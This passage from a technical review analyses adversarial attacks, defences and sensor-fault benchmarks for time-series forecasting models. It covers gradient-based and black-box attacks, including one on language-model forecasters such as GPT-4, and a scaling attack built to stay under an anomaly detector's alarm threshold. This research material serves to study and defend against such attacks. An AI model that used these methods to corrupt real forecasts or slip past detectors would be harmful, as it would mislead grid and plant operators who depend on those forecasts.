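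A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking. The masking probably comes from TimeMoE's "mixture of experts" design, in which a gate sends each part of the input to a few of many small subnetworks. A gradient only describes what happens while the gate's choice stays the same, so it doesn't capture the jump when an input moves to another expert. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the gate disrupts the gradients. They still list this kind of sparsity among the designs that may improve robustness, but their own SimBA results contradict that.

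For the targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of RED, so that it measures how much of the distance to the attacker's target curve the attack closed. A score of 1 means that the forecast matched the target. When the target was the original forecast at half its height, SimBA closed 60% of the distance for TimeMoE. PGD scored −0.13, so it moved the forecast away from the target. PGD could have scored 0 by leaving the input unchanged, so its negative score shows that the search failed, not that the model is robust.

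The same caution applies to targets that shift only part of the forecast. When the target moved a quarter of the forecast, PGD scored about −6 on UniTS and −4 on TimeMoE. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models resist such local changes because they smooth over time, but these results aren't evidence of resistance, since the attacks did worse than no attack at all. Targets that changed the whole forecast were easier to reach. On TimesFM, PGD closed 58% of the distance to a mirror image of the forecast and almost 80% of the distance to a forecast with an added drift.

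Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results. Zhang and colleagues explain that both models sort values into bins, which leaves no useful gradient. Under SimBA, Chronos had REDs between 0.05 and 1.11, and TabPFN-TS between 0.52 and 2.50. These figures are weak evidence of robustness, because SimBA made TimesFM look about 10 to 29 times less vulnerable than PGD did. A stronger test might compute the gradient as if the binning left the values unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did with image defences. This workaround may be unnecessary for TabPFN-TS, since Djilani and colleagues ran gradient attacks on the related TabPFNv2.

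The evidence for robustness is stronger for UniTS, because its REDs were low under both attacks and PGD was more effective than SimBA on every dataset, as expected. Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to pretraining on several tasks at once, but no experiment isolated the effect of that pretraining.

### A budget that depends on the units

Zhang and colleagues multiplied ε by the variance of the input window to treat large and small series alike. Variance has squared units, so this does not work on raw data. Suppose a grid's load has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. Its variance is 4, and ε = 0.25 allows changes of 1 megawatt, or half a standard deviation. In kilowatts, the standard deviation is 2,000 and the variance is 4,000,000, so the same ε allows changes of 1,000,000 kilowatts, or 500 standard deviations. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead would avoid the problem.

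The formula causes no problem if each series was first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, since the variance is then also 1. The fixed PGD step of 0.05 suggests that this was done, because a step that size would be negligible for a series measured in thousands. In that case, ε = 1 lets every reading move by a full standard deviation, ten times the limit that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used for classifiers, so the averages in the table include results for large perturbations.

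### One reading in 96 windows

Su and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that attacks of this kind can require the same reading to have different values. Forecasting models usually run on a sliding window. If each window holds 96 readings and moves forward one step at a time, a single reading appears in up to 96 inputs. An attack computed separately for each window can raise that reading in one input and lower it in the next. An attacker who tampers with the sensor cannot do both, because the historical record contains only one value for each time.

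Su and colleagues therefore assign one perturbation pₜ to each time step t and use it in every window that contains that step. To choose its direction, they add up the gradients from all those windows:

gₜ = sum over windows containing t of the gradient of L with respect to the reading at t

Suppose three windows contain the same reading, and their gradients for it are +3, −1 and −1. Separate attacks would raise the reading in the first window and lower it in the other two. The gradients sum to +1, so the shared attack raises the reading in all three, which does slightly less damage in two windows in exchange for more in the first. The attack takes ten such steps and carries over some momentum from each step to the next, a technique from image attacks. Each step needs one gradient per window, as in PGD.

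The researchers tested four forecasting networks on data from electricity transformers, electricity customers and road sensors, and compared their attack with eight others. Each attack could change a reading by at most 10%. When one of the other attacks produced conflicting values for a reading, the researchers picked one at random. ADJM, which was designed for forecasts, uses trained classifiers to choose which windows to attack and whether to push the forecast up or down. The table shows how much each attack raised the squared error of one network, TimesNet, on the road data.

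| Attack | Each window separately | One value per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Shared perturbation | – | 15.5% |

Requiring consistent perturbations removed most of the damage. The shared perturbation did about four times as much damage as the best of the other consistent attacks, but less than a fifth as much as FGSM without the consistency requirement. The drop from 85.9% to 3.8% exaggerates the effect of this requirement, because picking values at random is a poor way to adapt FGSM to it. On the transformer data, the shared attack did almost as well with one step as with ten, so adding up the gradients accounts for much of the gain.

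Averaged over the four networks, the shared attack raised the squared error by 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on the electricity data and 9.5% on the road data. The best of the other attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. The shared perturbations also transferred better, raising the error of other networks by 2% to 8% on average, possibly because adding gradients over many windows favours weaknesses that different networks share.

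PGD did less damage than FGSM throughout these experiments, more likely because of its settings than because of gradient masking, which such a result usually suggests. PGD started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so it could move a reading by at most the full budget. If the random start shifted a reading in the opposite direction to the attack, those steps could not bring it to the limit. If the gradient keeps its direction, PGD uses about three-quarters of the budget on average, while FGSM uses all of it.

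How far the objection applies depends on how often the forecaster runs and where the attacker intervenes. If an operator makes one forecast a day from one day of data, the windows hardly overlap, and a separate attack on each is feasible. An attacker who wants to spoil a single forecast also doesn't need to keep changes consistent across windows. Zhang and colleagues attacked each window by itself, so their results show what can happen to one forecast, not what a tampered sensor could do to a model that updates every hour. The same is true of the earlier direct adaptations. Most of the classifier results are unaffected, because the UCR series are separate recordings. At CERN, where the windows do overlap, Fink and colleagues also required consistency across overlapping windows when they attacked a run of consecutive ones.

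An attacker who intercepts the data on its way to the model could in principle send a different history each time. Su and colleagues point out that this means changing the same reading repeatedly, which is easy to detect. A program would only need to compare each new window with the last.

### Attacks that cannot see the future

The shared perturbation can't be used in this form against a live forecaster, because computing it requires future data. To choose the change at one time step, the method uses every window that contains that step. The last of these windows begins at that step, and its inputs and true outcomes extend another 191 steps. For hourly data, an attacker would need to know almost eight days of later readings before altering the current one. The method is still a useful stress test on stored data.

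In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for streaming data. The attacker knows the model but sees only a buffer of recent readings, and attacks fewer than 10% of time steps. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead. A second component gives a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker tracks the width of this range and applies FGSM or a related method when the width is in the top tenth of recent values.

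The paper reports that this selective attack raises the forecasting error by up to 2.42 times relative to an attack on every time step. The ratio counts the selective attack's error only at the time steps it chose. The table shows the root mean squared error on one household's data under the basic iterative method, on a scale where the data in the initial buffer run from 0 to 1.

| Limit on each change | Selective attack | Attack on every step | Ratio |
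|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 |

Tripling the budget more than doubled the forecast error under the attack on every step but barely changed it under the selective attack. A simple explanation is that most of the error under the selective attack was there already. A wide range normally means low confidence, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of high confidence. Their rule therefore picks moments when the model is least certain, such as sudden peaks in demand, and forecasts at those moments are poor even without an attack. No one has reported the error at the same moments on clean data, so the experiment shows that an attack can run within these limits but not how much harm it does.

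### An alarm in place of a norm

Operators of power grids and factories often run a detector that raises an alarm when readings look wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses such a detector to define the attack budget. An attack may change the readings by any amount, provided it does not set off more alarms than normal operation does. This removes the need to decide how many megawatts count as a "small" change, but it makes the result depend on the detector.

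One study examined Spacetime, a forecaster built from state-space models. Such a model keeps a list of numbers called the state. At each step, it multiplies the state by a matrix and combines the result with the new reading. The effect of an altered reading fades if the matrix shrinks the state and grows if the matrix enlarges it. In the simplest case, where the state is one number, multiplying by 0.95 at each step leaves 0.7% of a disturbance after 96 steps, while multiplying by 1.05 makes the disturbance 108 times as large.

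Anand and Pappas prove bounds on the error that an attack can cause in a simplified, fully linear version of Spacetime. The model's forecast is y = Hu, where u is the input window and H is a matrix, so the largest error that a perturbation of Euclidean size 1 can cause is exactly the largest singular value of H. This value is the largest factor by which H can stretch any input. The bounds on it can grow exponentially with the length of the window if the part of the model that reads the history is unstable, and with the length of the forecast if the part that generates the future is unstable. In a small experiment on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both lengths.

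Stability may help to explain why longer windows have had opposite effects in other studies. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the window from 128 to 512 readings and let PGD alter half of them, the error under attack grew more than sevenfold. Attacks did less damage to a recurrent network when Su and colleagues lengthened its window from 48 to 120. However, the attack budget in Zhang and colleagues' test also grew with the window, from 64 readings to 256.

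Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that multiplies the whole input window by one number and needs neither gradients nor access to the model. A roughly linear forecaster scales its forecast by the same number, so the attacker can work out how large the number can be before a detector raises an alarm. Suppose the true future has a Euclidean norm of 1,000, the forecaster predicts it well, and the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds 400. The attacker can scale the window by almost 1.4, which raises the forecast's norm to almost 1,400.

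On a dataset of US births, this crude scaling raised the mean absolute error to 922, while PGD raised it only to 379.5, barely above the 379.1 without an attack. On San Francisco traffic data, scaling did almost four times as much damage as PGD. A black-box attack again beat a white-box one, but gradient masking is probably not the cause here, because the forecaster is smooth. The version of PGD tested stops at the first step that would trigger the alarm, and its strength depends heavily on the step size. On electricity data, scaling did at least 33% more damage than PGD with a very small step.

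The scaling attack still needs the true future values to calculate the scaling factor. An attacker working in real time would have to estimate those values. This should be possible for a regular series such as daily electricity use, but it would make the alarm harder to avoid.

### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasting programs use general language models. LLMTime, for example, writes the past readings as text and has the model continue the sequence. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked LLMTime running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old. They also attacked Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to each dataset, and TimeGPT, a transformer pretrained on time series.

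The attacker sees only the forecasts and tries to turn them into random noise. The method adds a small random signal θ to the input, checks whether the forecast moved towards the noise target, and estimates a gradient from the answer:

g = (loss with θ − loss without θ) / θ

The attack then moves every reading by ε, which was limited to 2% of the dataset's mean, in the direction given by the sign of g. On traffic data from Istanbul, the attack raised GPT-4's mean squared error from 0.805 to 1.417, while random noise of the same intensity raised it to 0.883. Mistral's error rose from 0.826 to 1.744 under attack and to 1.054 with noise. Two ordinary forecasting networks were less affected. For one of them, iTransformer, the attack raised the error on the same data only from 1.081 to 1.097, a smaller increase than noise caused.

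These results are hard to interpret because a single step of the attack should do only slightly better than random noise. The numerator is a single number, so its sign is the same for every reading, and the sign of g either matches the sign of θ everywhere or is its opposite everywhere. One step therefore only selects between a random pattern of rises and falls and its mirror image. The large gap on the traffic data needs another explanation. Liu and colleagues may have repeated the step many times. Chance could also contribute, because language models can give different forecasts for identical inputs, and the results table has no measure of variation between runs.

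If the attack is this weak, its results also understate how vulnerable the models are to an attack that searches better. The comparison with iTransformer has the same limitation, because an attacker with that network's parameters could use PGD. Su and colleagues attacked iTransformer through its gradients and raised its squared error on electricity data by 55.6%, the largest increase for any network in their main experiments.

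### Defences

Few of these studies tested a defence, and Zhang and colleagues tested none. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the input or screening it for anomalies, because adversarial training would take a lot of computation for large pretrained models, but they leave filtering and screening to later work.

Anand and Pappas trained Spacetime further on inputs altered by PGD, with the true values as targets. The table shows the mean absolute error on three datasets, with an autoencoder as the detector. This network compresses and rebuilds each window of input, and raises an alarm when it rebuilds one badly.

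| Data | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

The error under attack fell by 3% to 16% on all three datasets. On the river data, the error on clean data fell further, so the damage done by the attack grew from 1.44 to 2.75. The attack barely affected the births forecasts before or after. Most of the improvement on these two datasets comes from better forecasts in general, which further training on clean data might also have produced. Only the traffic result looks like added robustness, where the damage fell by about 8%.

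The most dramatic figures come from a defence that changes the model from one forecast to the next. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) made copies of a trained transformer, added random noise to the parameters of a different part in each copy, and then trained every copy on attacked inputs. For each forecast, the system averages the predictions of several randomly chosen copies, so the attacker does not know which parameters to attack.

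On data about the energy use of household appliances, with columns scaled from 0 to 1, the basic iterative method raised the undefended model's root mean squared error to 3.865, almost four times the range of the quantity it was predicting. The defence cut the error by 98%, to 0.079. Against FGSM, it cut the error by 24%. Both attacks had a budget of ε = 0.5, so they could move every input by half its range in the training data.

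Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the random pool with a single model that had no adversarial training, so the 98% could come from the training alone. Comparing the pool with a single model trained on the same attacks would show whether the pool itself helps. They also trained a separate pool for each attack and tested it against that same attack, an advantage the defence would not have in practice.

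Where Bhardwaj and colleagues added the noise in the model mattered less. An older method that adds noise to all the parameters did better than theirs on weather data under FGSM and PGD, about the same on electricity load and worse on the appliance data. Both methods took between 6 and 91 times as long to train as a single model. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave attacks tailored to the defence for future work. An attacker with access to the pool could average the gradients of many copies and look for a perturbation that works on most of them, much as Su and colleagues average over windows.

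## Corruption tests for forecasting, modelled on image benchmarks

Sensors often fail without any attacker, for example when a battery runs low or a connection drops. A corruption benchmark for forecasting imitates such faults with preset damage to the data, rather than using an optimised attack.

### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Let E(s, c) be the share of ImageNet-C's photographs that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up these errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

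CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions; fog, for example, is harder than a change in brightness. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7%.

A lower score may only mean that the network was more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before dividing. Suppose AlexNet gets 45% of clean photographs and 85% of foggy ones wrong, and a newer network gets 25% and 65% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 65/85, or 76%, but its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 100%, because fog adds 40 points to both networks' error rates. In the real results, too, clean error fell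 a great deal from AlexNet to the ResNets, but relative robustness hardly changed.

They also discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions. Earlier researchers had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds, so a good score after such training would not show general robustness.

Image benchmarks use a shared set of corruptions, so researchers can compare scores across papers. The tests that applied preset corruptions to TabPFN's input tables each used a different list, so their results can't be compared directly. Two benchmarks from 2026 each propose a list of corruptions for forecasting.

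### Sensor faults in place of blur and fog

Many corruptions in ImageNet-C have physical causes. For example, motion blur appears when a camera moves, and frost forms on a cold lens. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents in studies of real sensors and selected eight faults for their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench.

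| Fault | Change to the recorded history | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant to every reading | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks the readings towards their mean | A quarter of the original variation |
| Noise | Adds random errors | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Raises one reading | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Slows down half of the window | 5 times slower |
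| Time compression | Speeds up half of the window | 10 times faster |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats the last good reading | Almost the whole window |
| Missing data | Interrupts all channels and repeats their last good readings | About half of the window |

The first four faults are value faults, the next two are timing faults, and the last two are availability faults, which remove information. A severity between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. For every fault except missing data, it also sets how many channels the fault affects, up to half of them. The benchmark draws a new severity for each of 10,000 test windows.

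The corruptions change only the history, and the model must still predict what really happened next. Windmann and colleagues therefore left out real changes in the physical process and faults that spread through a plant. Such events would alter the future too, so scoring them would require a simulator to work out what would have happened.

Some of the strongest settings are based partly on published measurements, but applying the faults to rescaled data can make them much milder. In aerospace studies, sensors with gain errors multiplied their readings by 0.3 to 0.7. With a factor of 0.5, a barometer would show 516.5 hectopascals when the true pressure is 1,033. In the benchmark, the same factor halves only the distance from the mean, so if the mean is 1,013, the barometer would show 1,023, which looks normal. Windmann and colleagues state that a good score is evidence of robustness only to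 the simulated faults, and that operators still need to test a model on recorded faults from their own system.

### Three scores for each forecaster

The benchmark uses four datasets and gives every model the previous 96 hours of data as input. On Beijing air quality and wind-turbine data, the models predict a single quantity for the next six hours. On data from an electricity transformer and from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, they predict every channel for the next 96 hours.

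The degradation ratio for a fault p compares the mean squared error with and without the fault:

D(p) = MSE(p) / MSE(clean)

Windmann and colleagues report the largest of the eight ratios, because an average could hide one severe failure. They also report the clean error and the error under the worst fault, because a ratio alone can favour a poor forecaster. The table compares Chronos-2, a newer version of the Chronos foundation model, with the trained model that had the lowest error under its worst fault and with a naive forecaster. The naive forecaster repeats the last reading on the first two datasets and the last 24 hours on the others.

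| Data | Model | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | Chronos-2 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 1.23 |
| Beijing air | GRU | 0.281 | 0.352 | 1.25 |
| Beijing air | Naive | 0.353 | 0.477 | 1.35 |
| Wind turbine | Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.16 |
| Wind turbine | GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
| Wind turbine | Naive | 0.389 | 0.514 | 1.32 |
| Transformer | Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 |
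| Transformer | DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| Transformer | Naive | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.29 |
| Road traffic | Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |
| Road traffic | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| Road traffic | Naive | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |

On the air and wind data, Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio of the seven models, but its clean error was about as high as that of the naive forecaster, which repeats the last reading. On the transformer and traffic data, Chronos-2 had the highest ratio, and a sensor stuck at one value reduced its accuracy the most. The naive forecaster had a lower ratio on both of these datasets but a larger error, so an operator would still prefer Chronos-2. The trained models did better than both, although they had the advantage of training on each dataset.

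Choosing a forecaster by clean error alone could be a mistake. PatchTST, a transformer, had the lowest clean error on traffic data, at 0.453, but its error under missing data was 0.759, higher than ModernTCN's 0.728. This ranking depends on how common severe faults are. When Windmann and colleagues sampled mild faults more often, PatchTST had the lower error, at 0.624 compared with 0.666 for ModernTCN. The benchmark does not estimate how often each severity occurs in practice.

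Missing data may also do less damage in a well-designed system than in the benchmark, which fills each gap with the last reading and does not mark the filled values as missing. Some forecasting models can use such markers, but the benchmark does not test that ability.

### Adversarial training against faulty sensors

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for improving robustness on five kinds of trained forecaster. One was PGD adversarial training, a technique developed for images. Another was training on simulated faults. The seven fault types used for this training, which included a drift that grows over time and short bursts of lost data, were different from the eight used in the test. A third method, RevIN, rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses the rescaling in the forecast.

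The table shows the average change in the worst-case ratio. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data | PGD training | Training on simulated faults | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | −0.136 | −0.039 | +0.053 |
| Wind turbine | −0.059 | −0.019 | +0.110 |
| Transformer | 0.000 | −0.001 | +0.124 |
| Road traffic | +0.023 | −0.025 | +0.267 |

PGD training helped on the air and wind data, where value faults, especially noise, did the most damage. On the air data, it lowered the average ratio from 1.38 to 1.25, removing about a third of the relative increase in error. Training on randomly perturbed inputs was the other leading method on these two datasets. PGD training raised average clean error by only 0.004 on the air data and lowered it on the other three datasets, whereas adversarial training on images often reduces clean accuracy.

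This is direct evidence that an image defence can help forecasting models, although against ordinary faults rather than attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, an image defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions considerably more stable under ordinary disturbances.

PGD training did not lower the ratio on traffic, where missing data did the most damage to the trained models. This is likely because PGD changes many readings by limited amounts, which is more like adding noise than freezing them for 40 hours.

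The traffic result also comes partly from dividing the error under the worst fault by the clean error. For the forecaster TSMixer, PGD training lowered the worst-fault error from 0.814 to 0.783 and the clean error from 0.631 to about 0.570. The ratio still rose from 1.29 to 1.37 because the clean error fell further.

Training on simulated faults had the best average ratio on traffic, but the gain came mainly from PatchTST, whose ratio fell by 0.174. The average ratio of the other four forecasters rose by 0.012. The training and test faults are also fairly similar, since the lost-data bursts used in training and the missing-data fault in the test both fill gaps with the last good reading. Still, the average improvement on traffic held when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and model search with two other random seeds. On the air and wind data, the effect of this training changed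 direction between seeds.

RevIN lowered error on the clean transformer and traffic data but made the forecasters more sensitive to faults on all four datasets. RevIN's design may explain the added sensitivity, because if bad readings shift the mean of the window, reversing the rescaling adds the same shift to the forecast.

### Larger faults in TS-Fault

*TS-Fault* tests 21 forecasters on six datasets: four from electricity transformers, one of electricity use and one of weather. It has four modes of fault, each at five levels of difficulty:

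- **Time-warped shock:** a brief event, such as a spike, appears in the history at a distorted time.
- **Dependency fracture:** several channels react to a shared event with the wrong delay, strength or direction.
- **Regime transition with missing data:** the trend, seasonal pattern and noise change, and blocks of readings disappear around the change.
- **Cascading failure:** a faulty sensor distorts the readings of other channels and causes some of them to drop out.

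The benchmark applies each fault to a part of the history that matters to the forecast, such as a stretch near a change in trend. It uses 20 pairs of clean and damaged windows for each combination of dataset, mode and level, for 2,400 pairs in total. Each window contains 336 readings, and the models predict the next 96.

The shock and fracture modes raised no model's median error by more than 18%. In the regime mode, the median increase ranged from 9% for an LSTM to about 87,000% for TimesFM, a foundation model. In the cascade mode, it ranged from 8% to about 10,000%.

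The paper also ranks the models by accuracy on clean data and by robustness. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.544, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The paper concludes that choosing a forecaster by its error on clean data systematically favours fragile models.

### Measuring the faults with a naive forecaster

The naive forecaster in *TS-Fault* repeats the last reading, and its median error rose by about 27,400% in the regime mode. It has no learned assumptions that could fail, and its forecast changes only if the last reading changes, so its error shows how far the faults move that reading.

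At the hardest level, its mean squared error across all four modes was 283.6, compared with 1.24 on clean data. The shock and fracture modes left its median error unchanged. If its mean error also stayed near 1.24 in those modes, the other two must average

(4 × 283.6 − 2 × 1.24) / 2 ≈ 566

Moving the last reading by d adds about d² to the squared error, so the typical displacement is about √565, or 24. The clean errors suggest that the benchmark rescales each channel to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual with these datasets, which would make the displacement about 24 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 5 standard deviations at the mildest level. For a grid with an average load of 500 megawatts and a standard deviation of 50, a displacement of 24 standard deviations could produce a reading of 1,700 megawatts or −700, either of which a simple range check would catch.

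The growth in error across the levels supports this explanation. The levels are named d02, d04, d06, d08 and d10. If the displacement grows in proportion to these numbers, the added squared error should reach 4, 9, 16 and 25 times its value at the mildest level. For the naive forecaster, it reached 3.9, 9.6, 18.2 and 25.8 times. For most of the other models, including the linear ones and the foundation models, total error also grew by a factor of 22 to 28 from the mildest to the hardest level. Any forecaster whose output moves in proportion to its input should show similar growth.

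The definitions also explain why the modes differ so much. A shock or fracture affects a limited part of the history, and the naive forecaster's results show that it usually leaves the last reading unchanged. Regime and cascade changes last from their start to the end of the history. The paper attributes the gap to whether a fault affects only the observations or the process behind them. But the modes also differ in the size of the damage and in whether it reaches the most recent readings, which matter most to many forecasters.

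The correct answer is also disputable in the regime mode, because the benchmark rewrites the history as if the process had changed but keeps the original future as the target. Suppose a grid's load stayed near 500 megawatts, but the rewritten history shows it starting to rise by 10 megawatts an hour because the grid has entered emergency operation. A good forecaster would expect the rise to continue, and the benchmark would count that forecast as wrong because the original load stayed near 500. Windmann and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding changes in the process.

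### Why recurrent networks hardly changed

The LSTM and the GRU, a simpler recurrent network, had almost the same error at every level of difficulty. The LSTM's rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. *TS-Fault* suggests that recurrent networks dilute a fault by smoothing over time. Their limited output range may be a simpler reason. In the usual design, each number in an LSTM's hidden state is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a hyperbolic tangent between −1 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant b:

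|forecast| ≤ |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| + |b|

No input can push the forecast beyond this limit. A GRU's state also stays between −1 and 1. Linear forecasters have no such limit, and neither does PatchTST, which rescales each window and reverses the rescaling afterwards.

A forecaster that ignored its input and always predicted the long-run average would look perfectly robust in this test, with a ratio of exactly 1. Its squared error on rescaled data would be about 1. Only the LSTM and the GRU had a lower average error under the faults, both at about 0.78. The next best model, a convolutional network called TCN, had an error of 7.4. Convolutional networks usually have no fixed output limit, so such a limit may not be the only thing that helps.

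Clipping every reading to within four standard deviations before giving it to each model would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the ranking changed greatly, the original ranking would mainly reflect how models respond to impossible values.

### How a ratio punishes a low clean error

Even with suitable faults, the degradation ratio can make inaccurate models look robust, as the relative error deviation (RED) does for attacks. On the electricity data in *TS-Fault*, the linear forecaster DLinear had half the naive forecaster's error under the faults, but its degradation ratio was eight times as high.

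| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.126 | 85.0 | 676 |
| Naive | 2.01 | 171.3 | 85 |

The same thing happens with moderate faults. Windmann and colleagues had Chronos-2 forecast the transformer data six hours ahead. When it predicted all seven channels, the worst fault raised its error from 0.263 to 0.379, a ratio of 1.44. When it predicted only the oil temperature, which is much easier, its error rose from 0.019 to 0.112, a ratio of 5.97. The second ratio was about four times the first, even though the added error was smaller.

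This by itself makes the correlation of −0.544 more negative, because the robustness ranking uses the relative increase in error. When the 21 models are ranked by their average error under the faults instead, the correlation with clean accuracy is about +0.05, so clean accuracy does not predict which model will have the lowest or highest error under these faults.

Ranking models' robustness by their median increase over all the settings causes another problem. Half the settings belong to the mild modes and half to the severe ones, so the median falls near the boundary between them and reflects neither group well. The naive forecaster ranks fourth for robustness and DLinear twentieth, although DLinear's average error under the faults is about half the naive forecaster's.

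ImageNet-C's corruption error avoids the degradation ratio's main weakness by dividing by the errors of a fixed baseline. If the baseline is the naive forecaster, which repeats the last reading, a similar calculation from the average errors gives 0.52 for DLinear, 0.64 for iTransformer, 1.26 for TimesFM and 1.28 for Chronos. By this measure, TimesFM did about a quarter worse than the naive forecaster, whereas its degradation ratio of 555 is more than five times the naive forecaster's 106.

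### Foundation models in the two benchmarks

The table compares degradation ratios on ETTh1, an electricity transformer dataset included in both benchmarks. The SensorFault-Bench figures are for the worst of the eight faults, and the *TS-Fault* figures are averages over all modes and levels.

| Model | SensorFault-Bench | TS-Fault |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| DLinear | 1.25 | 150 |
| PatchTST | 1.31 | 190 |
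| Repeats the last cycle | 1.29 | 231 |
| Chronos-2 / Chronos | 1.45 | 371 |

The order is almost the same, although most of the ratios are more than 100 times as high in *TS-Fault*. The benchmarks tested different versions of Chronos, but the forecaster that repeats the last cycle shows the same increase, so the main cause must be the faults, not the foundation model.

In both benchmarks, Chronos models also lose more accuracy than the other forecasters on this dataset, but the severity of the loss differs. In SensorFault-Bench, Chronos-2 still had a lower error under its worst fault than the naive forecaster. In *TS-Fault*, Chronos did worse than both baselines that repeat past values. One possible reason is that it extrapolates false trends, which is a real weakness if the trend comes from a faulty sensor.

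*TS-Fault* notes that foundation models may have seen public test series during pretraining. This overlap could also inflate these ratios by making the models' clean errors too low.

### Errors on undamaged series

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that corrupting inputs cannot reveal how a model handles different kinds of undamaged series. If a forecaster always predicts half of the true trend, a small fault in the input may leave this error unchanged, so the degradation ratio stays near 1. The error on clean data includes the mistake but does not identify its cause.

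One test changes the process that generates the data. A program produces 200 readings from a known rule, and the model forecasts the next 200. The test then changes one parameter of the rule, keeps the random noise the same and checks whether the forecast changes accordingly. It covered Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six patterns, with 50 noise sequences for each.

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both reproduced the wavelength of a regular wave at every setting. They had more trouble with a zigzag line that rises by 1 per step, then falls by 1 per step, reversing at regular intervals. Chronos-2 failed to reproduce this pattern when the line reversed every 50 steps or more, and TimesFM-2.5 failed when it reversed every 25 steps or more. Neither benchmark of sensor faults would have isolated this failure, because it occurs on undamaged data.

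Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly each value depends on the one before. This conclusion is weaker. One of their test processes is

yₜ = β · yₜ₋₁ + noise

With β = 0.3 and a last reading of 2, the forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are 0.6, 0.18, 0.054 and so on, which soon look like a flat line. The noise is unpredictable, so a good forecast leaves it out. But Jander and colleagues estimate β from the forecast, and a smooth forecast can give a high estimate even when the model has learned the process correctly.

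The failure on alternating lines is more convincing because that process has very little noise. But the longest interval is not a fair test. When the direction changes every 100 steps, the 200 readings contain only one change, which is too little evidence that the pattern will repeat.

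## Saliency maps and occlusion on time series

A saliency map scores each reading and is meant to show which ones a forecaster relied on. The forecaster's error under a simulated fault does not reveal this. On images, a viewer can often see whether the highlighted region makes sense. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights only the grass, something is probably wrong. But most viewers cannot tell whether a map is right when it highlights readings 310 to 340 of a vibration signal.

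### Three ways to score a reading

Suppose a model watches a machine through three sensors for four time steps. It adds up the readings at each step, squares the four totals, and uses half their sum as its score for "fault":

S = ½ · Σₜ (Aₜ + Bₜ + Cₜ)²

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sensor C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
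| Total | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The score is ½ · (1 + 1 + 25 + 1) = 14, mostly because of sensor B at time 3.

Gradient saliency scores each reading by the derivative of S with respect to it, the same quantity that FGSM uses. Here the derivative equals the total for that time step, so all three sensors get a 5 at time 3. This is correct for small changes, since raising any of the three readings slightly would have the same effect, but it doesn't show which sensor produced the high score. The gradient can also be close to zero for a decisive reading if the model's output has levelled off.

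Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

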